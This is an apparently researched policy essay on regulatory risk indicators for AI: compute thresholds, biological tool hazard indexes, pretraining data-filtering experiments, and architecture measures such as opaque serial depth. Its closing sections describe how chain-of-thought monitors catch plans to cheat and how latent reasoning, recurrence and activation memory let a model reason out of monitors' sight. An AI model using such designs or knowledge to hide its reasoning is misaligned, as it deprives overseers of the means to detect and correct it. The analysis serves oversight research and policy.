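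Predicting the effects of mutations is a particularly useful test, because it matters both for medicine and for judging how a virus might change. If ability at this task rose steadily with compute, a compute threshold would have a sound basis for at least one kind of hazard. But GEMME, a tiny model, placed tenth in the ranking that Rivera cites, which is evidence against a steady rise. GEMME performed well with almost no training compute, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include nearly every other model in biology. Scaling may still help, since nine models did better than GEMME and some of them may be large.

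Epoch AI now thinks that data availability and quality limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. This is a judgement about the field rather than the result of a controlled comparison, and scale could still have a real effect within a family of models that share a design and dataset. But a regulator's threshold has to work across families, where differences in task and data may easily outweigh differences in compute.

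### Rating tools by hazard

The broadest attempt to rate biological tools by hazard is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe published in 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team gathered 1,131 tools in eight categories, taking 890 from the scientific literature, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from targeted searches. It judged that 367 of them might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 for close assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and potential misuses. It then rated each tool's maturity, availability and misuse-relevant capabilities, and combined the ratings into one score.

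RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the band of highest concern. It rated another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case assessment, and recommended no immediate action on the other 29. At least eight of the Red tools (more than 60%) are open source.

The high share of open tools may partly reflect the scoring. Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool can rank above an equally capable one that its developer keeps private. This is reasonable for assessing how easily someone could misuse a tool today, but it makes the score less suitable for testing indicators such as compute or training data, which cannot predict whether the developer will later publish the model.

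Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open datasets, but does not compare the hazard scores with compute. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison either. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the 57 tools, apparently to avoid guiding people who might misuse them.

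A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have caught most of the 13 Red tools only if at least seven of them exceeded it. The four biological models identified above did, but nobody outside the project can confirm that all four are Red. Even if they are, the threshold would have missed most of the Red tools unless at least three less well-known ones also exceeded it.

The 57 tools are also a poor sample for measuring how closely hazard follows compute, because the team chose them for looking advanced and differing from one another. The 23% that rated Red is therefore not an estimate of how common hazardous tools are among all 1,131. Leaving out the weaker tools could hide a real correlation between compute and hazard, just as height seems to matter little among professional basketball players because nearly all are tall.

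The scores rest on expert judgement about what a tool could contribute to an attack. Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research on whether AI increases biological risk and found it nascent and often speculative. Sara Hooker, whose criticism of compute thresholds informed Cohere's policy primer, is a co-author. But people who are more worried about biological models have a similar complaint. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers have built several tests of how much chatbots help with biology but still lack basic measurements of what biological models can do.

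Hazard scores for biological AI tools also cannot be checked against outcomes, because nobody has recorded a large-scale harm caused with such a tool. Safety engineers can compare a car's crash-test rating with deaths in that car model. But two teams of experts could rank the same biological tools in opposite orders, and neither could be shown to be wrong.

Surveys miss some tools. NTI reports that companies such as Nabla and Isomorphic Labs do not give outsiders access to their latest models, which makes it harder to know what those models can do. Public tools can also be missing. Manlangit and colleagues found two successors of RFDiffusion in a specialised Epoch AI database but not in the general one, and could not find ProteinMPNN, an influential protein-design tool, in any of Epoch AI's data. A regulator who relied on such lists to find models below a compute threshold would overlook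 some of the best-known ones.

### Where compute and capability separate in language models

Compute and capability are so closely related in language models that Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer doesn't publish enough to calculate it. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, using only their scores, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is modest because language models differ in compute by factors of thousands, and it is good evidence that a compute threshold can separate the strongest of these models from the weakest.

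Epoch AI bases the estimates on models that use compute at least as efficiently as Llama 3, because older models get lower scores from the same compute. Even so, DeepSeek-V2 scored as well as the method would predict for a model with 4.6 times its compute. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how long they run before answering.

In a 2025 article with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI described three ways compute had become a less reliable guide. One is that some operations add more capability than others. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so counting every operation equally made little difference. Then OpenAI released o1, which it probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level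 science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. Part of the gain came from the extra time o1 spends on each answer, and outsiders don't know exactly how much compute OpenAI added.

No threshold in use could have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put o1 at no more than about 4.2 × 10^25. Both figures are above the European threshold and below the American one. The difference between them is also far smaller than the typical error in the estimates, so a survey would have recorded two models with the same compute and very different abilities.

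Legal totals may also leave out some of the compute that developers use. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by a stronger model, GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Biden's order, unlike the European rules, did not count the compute used to generate such synthetic data. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In 2025 OpenAI researchers partly credited a reward model for their system's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The usual totals leave out the compute that goes into reward models and into the stronger model in distillation.

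A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment than without them. *Beyond Training* adds that a developer can replace training compute with compute at the time of use, for instance by having the model attempt a problem many times. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that normally requires 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 this way, so the model would fall below both general thresholds.

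At the time of the article, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The growth in reasoning training can't continue at that rate for long, because it would soon use up a developer's whole budget. Despite these problems, Epoch AI and its co-authors would keep compute as a way to decide which models deserve scrutiny, partly because the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to come from the largest budgets.

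Compute can also overstate capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed people in February 2025, which many took as a sign that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile, but Transformer argued that the race to scale up wasn't over. A large but unimpressive model is only a false alarm if the compute threshold is used as a filter.

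Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, from the model's benchmark scores. If a model performs worse than its compute would predict, this method underestimates its compute and hides the mismatch. A survey that used such estimates to test whether compute predicts capability would partly be comparing benchmark scores with themselves. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and labels its estimates for only nine of them high-precision.

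### How many models the general thresholds cover

That list runs to mid-2025. Besides the 33 models, it includes 22 that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but might exceed it. All 33 generate language or video, and Epoch AI looked for biological models at this scale without finding any. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted that the number of models above compute thresholds would rise quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above 10^26 FLOP under three scenarios for investment and the number of developers.

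| Threshold | Estimated count, mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus up to 22 uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80 (Epoch AI) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 235 by 2030, with scenarios from 61 to 528 (Epoch AI) |

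To get from 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 to Kumar and Manning's range, developers would have to add between 20 and 78 models a year. If dozens of models passed that threshold in the months after April 2026, as Bertuzzi reported was likely, growth was at least fast enough to reach the lower end of the range.

The legal count could be higher than these figures because Epoch AI's projections include only notable models and count each new training run once. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it, are therefore a single entry. The gap is wider at lower levels of compute. In May 2025, at least 324 models of all kinds were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission begins to consider a language model general-purpose, but only 156 of them met Epoch AI's criteria for notability.

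A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models low. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 new models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. A regulator could also raise a fixed threshold from time to time. Either way, the models that drop out of scope would be more capable than today's models with the same compute. If better methods continue to be worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a run of just under 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 would match the capability of a mid-2025 run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than five times the estimated compute of Grok-3. A European threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP would exempt the 2028 model.

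## Experiments that remove data from training

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a model's data from the effect of its size, which surveys can't easily do. Researchers train the same model twice, with the same architecture, settings and amount of training, but leave one class of data out of the second run. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two models comes from the missing data. If the filtering works, the second model does worse on the removed subject and about equally well on everything else. If it does worse on both, the filtering has made the model weaker overall.

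Removing data also shrinks the training set, which could weaken a model regardless of what the removed data was about. Researchers therefore add other material or repeat the remaining data slightly more often. They also have to keep the test items, and close copies of them, out of both training sets. Every comparison requires training at least two models from scratch, so the published experiments mostly involve models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

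### What developers left out

In the best-known cases, developers excluded biological data as a safety measure. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Arc Institute's 2026 update on the model, *Evo 2*, reports that this weakened the model's predictions for human viruses and that the sequences it generated for proteins of pathogenic viruses were "effectively random".

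Bacteriophages stayed in Evo 2's training data, and 16 of the 285 phage designs that researchers tested worked in the laboratory. The contrast with the excluded viruses suggests that the model is useful only for the kinds of virus it has learned from, but doesn't isolate the effect of the exclusion. The designs were based on a phage with only 11 genes, and the researchers had given the model extra training on similar phages.

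*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, concludes from Evo 2 that a dataset's composition shapes a model's capabilities. That is probably right, but measuring the size of the effect would require an otherwise identical model also trained on the viruses excluded from Evo 2's data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. They report that the developers of ESM3-open did find a substantial loss of performance on viral mutations and little loss elsewhere. That result comes from one exclusion at one model size, so it doesn't show whether the effect grows as models get larger.

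### Removing viruses from a protein model

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the fullest comparison so far. The team includes researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They trained 23 models with the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on a public database of about 49.5 million protein sequences, and the others on versions of the database with some or all viral proteins removed.

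| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The filters are nested, so each one removes everything that the narrower ones remove. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 315 billion.

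The team tested the models on three tasks. The first, which resembles the models' training, is to predict a hidden building block of a protein from the rest of the sequence. The second is to predict the effects of mutations by ranking mutated versions of a protein. Researchers compare the model's ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team used 217 sets of measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. The third task is to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds.

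Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model. The team found no statistically significant drop in smaller models. On the folding task, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on viral proteins and gained 0.6 points on others. Predictions of hidden amino acids got worse for viral proteins at every model size but barely changed for non-viral ones, so the filter had removed something specific to viruses.

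The effect of scale is the most important result for regulation. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. The model trained without viral proteins gained only 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the unfiltered model gained 0.232 and the filtered model gained 0.231, so the filtered model kept 99% of the benefit of being larger. The 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure is wide, from 13% to 60%, but even its upper end is far below 99%.

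The two viral gains differ by 0.125, almost exactly the gap between the two models at 3 billion parameters, so there was practically no gap at 8 million parameters. The smallest model learned too little from viral proteins for removing them to affect its predictions of mutations, but the data began to matter as the model grew.

### How much data it takes

Removing a small part of the data produced most of the effect. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed about one sequence in 900 and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161, about 1.6 times as much.

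This is a serious problem for any rule about what the training data *primarily* consist of. All 23 models learned only from biological sequences, so the data condition in Biden's executive order would have put them in the same category. Yet they differed substantially in what they could predict about viruses, because of data that made up 0.11% to 4.8% of the total.

When the team removed only some virus families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the model got worse mainly at those families and changed little on others. This supports grading data by organism, as the Biosecurity Data Levels do. A regulator would learn more by asking which virus families a model was trained on than whether it was trained on biological data.

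### One virus family

Most of the loss was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Six of the 31 viral mutation tests concern retroviruses, and on those the 3-billion-parameter model's rank correlation fell by 0.342 on average. These six tests account for slightly more than half of the total drop:

(6 × 0.342) / (31 × 0.124) ≈ 0.53

On the other 25 tests, the average drop was about 0.07. On nine tests involving the influenza virus family, it was only 0.018. Retroviruses were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. They also accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict hidden building blocks, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences.

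Filtering probably hurt predictions for retroviruses most because the unfiltered model was best at them. Across virus families, filtering tended to do more damage where the unfiltered model's predictions were better. ESM-2 models are rather poor at viral proteins compared with other protein language models, so a stronger model might lose more on influenza too. For these particular models, though, the label "trained on viral data" would have been a useful indicator of their ability with one virus family but not with several others.

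At the two largest model sizes, the filter worsened predictions of a viral protein's fitness, roughly how well it functions, more than predictions of its stability. A model can probably learn much of what it needs to know about stability from non-viral proteins, since most proteins have to hold their shape. If so, leaving out viral data most affects the predictions that are most specific to viruses.

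Some features of the experiment limit how far a regulator can rely on it. The team used a single architecture and trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between model sizes. Training also stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models took 500,000. In the larger models, the damage to viral predictions was still growing when training stopped, which suggests that full-length training would have produced a bigger effect.

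### The compute of the largest models

The formula 6ND gives the training compute of the models with 3 billion parameters:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about one-eighteenth of 10^23 FLOP, the American order's threshold for biological models. With 500,000 steps at the same number of tokens per step, the total would have been about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fifth of the threshold. The order would therefore have exempted all 23 models, including those in which viral data made the clearest difference.

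A lower compute threshold alone would not have solved the problem, because the filtered and unfiltered models of each size took the same compute to train and would fall on the same side of any threshold.

### Removing knowledge from language models

Experiments with language models have produced a similar pattern, although the researchers removed text about a subject and not biological sequences.

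In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training, including a lot of harmless biology. A second version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final phase, and it restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

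O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original set was a poor test, because a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. The removal also resisted tampering more than ten times as well as safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

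But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. In an "open-book" test, which gave the models a relevant scientific abstract with each question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A training-data indicator is therefore of little use for judging a model that can search the web, if the information is online. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone who can run such a search could also read the results without a model's help. They expect filtering to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and less well for tendencies such as toxicity, where training data affects a model's behavior more than its knowledge.

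Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would yield 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. Scores in prose, programming, mathematics and natural science did not drop significantly. The result shows that filtering can be selective, but the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove.

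In Anthropic's experiments, a large language model with written instructions classified artificial test documents best. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after their main classifier, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. A developer could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that it had filtered its data with a highly accurate classifier, even if the filter had achieved nothing.

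### Filtering at different scales

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

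Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by how little compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, removing documents was equivalent to dividing the training compute by about 30, and removing words and phrases to dividing it by more than 7,000. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Biology scores fell slightly when the filter removed words and phrases, and scores outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably with either method.

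In the effective-compute formula, C_eff = g × C, filtering reduced g for medicine to about 1/7,000 and apparently changed it little for unrelated subjects. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different effective compute on one subject. A regulator who knows only a model's total training compute can estimate its general ability but could misjudge its effective compute in a particular field by several orders of magnitude.

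Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. For this comparison, they removed texts on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language from the filtered models' training data, but kept texts on virology. The filtered models fell further behind on the missing subjects as model size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn things that only specialised texts contain. This explanation would also fit the protein results, since the smallest ESM-2 model lost almost nothing on viral mutations.

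Roland and colleagues also tested an incomplete filter. Only half of the training data was labelled, so the filter could remove only the labelled part of each subject. The resulting model predicted text on those subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. A developer's statement that it excluded a subject is therefore informative only if the exclusion was nearly complete, which outsiders can rarely check. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter dangerous material, but none has published precisely what it removed, how much, or how it evaluated the result.

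### Using data and compute together

The type of training data thus has a causal effect on what a model can do, and the effect grows with model size. This supports using data and compute together as risk indicators. A lower compute threshold for models trained on certain data makes sense only if additional compute makes those models better at the tasks that cause concern. The same increase in compute improved performance on viral proteins about three times as much when the training data included viral proteins as when it did not.

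The 23 protein models can serve as a small test case for rules based on compute, training data or both. A rule requiring an evaluation of any model trained with more than 10^21 FLOP would cover the five models with 650 million parameters and the three with 3 billion, regardless of their training data. A rule covering any model trained on proteins from human viruses would apply to the five unfiltered models, including one with 8 million parameters that gained almost nothing from viral data on the mutation task. A rule with both conditions would cover only the unfiltered models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, in which viral data clearly improved predictions of viral mutations.

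The example makes the combined rule look better than it is, because a threshold of 10^21 FLOP happens to suit these models and they all share one architecture. GEMME, the tiny model that predicts mutations well, would fall below any compute threshold that separates large ESM-2 models from small ones.

A data label can also overstate what a model can do. Roland and colleagues developed a training method that puts most of what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module. When the developer switches the module off, the model performs much like one never trained on the data. A rule based on training data would still flag the model, but that mistake is tolerable if the only consequence is an evaluation.

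Wrongly labelling a model low-risk is the more worrying mistake. Maiwald and colleagues found that later training on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $100, so a label assigned at release can become inaccurate. The European test for modified models wouldn't detect such a change because it considers only compute. The absence of hazardous training data is therefore a weak reason to exempt a model that anyone can download and retrain, though the presence of such data is still a good reason to evaluate a model. The label is more reliable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the developer controls any further training. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that governments may also need to control access to the models or the data.

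### What nobody has tested

All of these filters removed sequences or text. None of the experiments compared models pre-trained with and without functional data, so they don't test the central assumption of the Biosecurity Data Levels, that such data contribute most to dangerous capabilities. The protein results are slight evidence against that assumption, because ESM-2's predictions of viral mutations improved considerably with scale even though it was pre-trained on sequences alone.

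It is also unclear how far the results extend to models that design new sequences. ESM-2 is mainly a tool for scoring and analysing existing proteins, while much of the concern about biological AI is about new sequences. Evo 2's "effectively random" output suggests that filtering also affects design, but only a comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2 could show how much of the randomness is due to the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues also expect filtering to be less effective in protein models that look up related sequences while they run, much as it was for language models in the open-book test.

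The largest language models in these experiments whose compute is public are those in *Deep Ignorance*. They took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula 6ND, roughly 1/440 of the European threshold for systemic risk. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with each increase in scale that researchers have tried, but a much more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

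The hardest step is inferring danger from test scores. A fall of 0.124 in rank correlation could make a model useless to an attacker or make no practical difference. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk for this class of model. Until one does, a regulator who considers both training data and compute can identify which models are better at predicting viral proteins, but cannot say how good a model has to be before it is dangerous.

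## Evidence on model architecture

Maiwald and colleagues varied the training data and kept the architecture fixed. Few experiments do the reverse, so the case for architecture as a risk indicator rests mostly on reasoning about how designs work and on calculations from their specifications. Heim and Koessler gave architecture as a whole a low rating, but the proposed indicators are narrower. Parameter count, the types of input and output, and the combination of several models would indicate what a system can do. Latent reasoning (reasoning in a model's internal numbers), recurrence and persistent memory would indicate that a system will be hard for people to supervise.

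### Parameter counts

An ordinary "dense" model has one parameter count, but a mixture-of-experts model has two, total and active, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The name of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives both counts, 122 billion parameters in total and about 10 billion active per token. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a paper on making models' reasoning easier to check, used this model as a judge when training smaller ones.

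The choice of number can decide whether a law applies. Suppose Alibaba had trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND then gives two very different results:

Active parameters: 6 × (1.0 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Total parameters: 6 × (1.22 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Only the first is a fair estimate of training compute. A regulator who mistakenly used the total would place the model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although its training compute was about an eighth of that.

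Neither the total nor the active parameter count is a good measure of a mixture-of-experts model's capability. Such a model usually performs better than a dense model the size of its active part and worse than one the size of the whole. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the number of parameters without specifying which count to use. Unlike the active count, the total adds information to a compute threshold, because it indicates roughly how much the model can store and how large a machine a user needs to run it. Nobody has shown that any particular total separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

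### Inputs, outputs and combinations

A model's modalities, the types of data it accepts and produces, are easy to check but are only a rough indicator of risk. They would not distinguish Maiwald and colleagues' 23 protein models from one another. A text-only model may also have some biological ability, because it can process a protein sequence typed as letters. Modality mostly indicates what data the model was trained on, so a regulator who can see the training data learns little more from it.

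Combinations of models, like the pair in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, are harder to capture because the danger would not be apparent from either model's specification. A developer can describe the combinations it sells, but not the ones its customers will build. Whether models work together therefore depends on how people use them, and only tests of the whole system can establish what it can do.

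### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

The features linked to oversight have a stronger theoretical basis. Before answering a hard question, a chatbot or an AI agent writes out its working as text, called its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another language model, can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text.

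A standard transformer's design forces it to do long reasoning in text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below produced for the current token and all earlier ones. After the top layer, the model picks one new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the token the model picked. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the text to a scratchpad for working through a mathematics problem.

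Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and a model's layers can complete at most 100 of these steps in one pass. The model then needs at least five passes and has to pass intermediate results forward through its text at least four times. This limit applies only to steps that must happen in order, so the model can still do a very large amount of work in parallel within each pass.

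This argument shows that the results must go through the text, but not that a person will understand the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) attributes the text's readability to pre-training, because a model that learned to predict human writing tends to use words with their usual meanings. Later training can weaken that tendency without any change to the architecture.

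*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes the ability to monitor AI models through their written reasoning as an opportunity that could easily disappear. It advises developers to consider how their decisions, including the choice of architecture, affect monitorability, or how well others can tell what a model is doing. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that a move to architectures that reason internally was probably the most worrying threat to monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until other methods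 of inspection provide as much insight.

### How other designs avoid the text

COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the activations from a model's last layer back into its first layer without choosing a token. The model can repeat this many times before it writes anything. Each step can also pass on much more information than a token would. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a single token carries at most about 17 bits of information. The model's activations are lists of 2,048 numbers, which could hold almost 33,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

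A looped transformer sends the activations through the same layers several times before it picks each token, a technique also known as recurrent depth. Looping adds operations but no parameters, so anyone estimating training compute with the formula 6ND has to count each parameter once for every time the model uses it per token.

Memory can also hide a model's reasoning over longer periods. A monitor can read notes that a model saves as text, but a model that saves activations can resume its reasoning in another session without ever writing it down. Some experimental models instead adjust their own parameters while working on a task, which can also carry hidden results forward.

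### Measuring unseen computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. They represent everything the system does as a network of simple operations and mark the points where people can read the result, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between those points, in the shallowest reasonably sized network that computes the same thing. Finding the shallowest network is generally impractical, so they calculate an upper limit on the depth from a network they can write down.

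The paper's example is a tiny neural network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which takes two steps in a row. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function. This takes four steps, because adding four numbers takes two steps when the first two additions happen at the same time. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three steps. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

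For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the upper limits on depth range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so a 27-fold increase in size raised the limit only 2.6-fold. Depth also doesn't track total parameter count in mixture-of-experts models. An automatic calculator gave a limit of 4,096 for a design with 91 billion total and 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The mixture-of-experts design looks far more powerful by total parameters but allows less unseen reasoning. This is only one example, and the design has just 28 layers, so other mixture-of-experts models could be deeper.

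Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for standard transformers, using a slightly different count of operations:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (the length of its list of activations), and S is the number of tokens in the text. The formula rounds both logarithms up to whole numbers. A model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384 has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300, when it processes a text of about a million tokens. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but raises the depth only to 9,700. The table shows the effect of other designs on the same model.

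| Design | Passes through the layers without readable text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1 | 9,300 |
| Looped transformer with 4 loops | 4 | 37,200 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9.3 million |
| Memory made of activations | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the research group Redwood Research, found no open model that writes out its chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. The gap between current models and latent reasoning is large enough that even a quite imprecise threshold could separate them, which makes the measure attractive to a regulator. Looped models fall in between, and the effect of a few loops would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in depth.

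A developer can calculate the depth before training begins, which is a considerable advantage over capability evaluations. This is possible because of a deliberate choice about which outputs count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the person doing the calculation. Sheffield and colleagues count outputs as readable only if the model learned them from material that people can understand, such as text or code, and the developer has not added new kinds of output or retrained the model to use the old ones as a code for something else. Ordinary post-training never changes the result, even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible. The measure therefore shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows between pieces of text, but not whether people can follow the text.

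### Does greater depth make models harder to monitor?

This became a public dispute in September 2026, when *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of both the 2025 paper and the depth measure, said that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its most advanced models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons unrelated to architecture, according to a Chinese translation of his statement in IT之家's news report *OpenAI首席科学家回应"AI推理不透明"争议* (2026). Pachocki had also co-written the 2025 paper, as Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

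Nobody outside OpenAI disputes that Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its working. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes.

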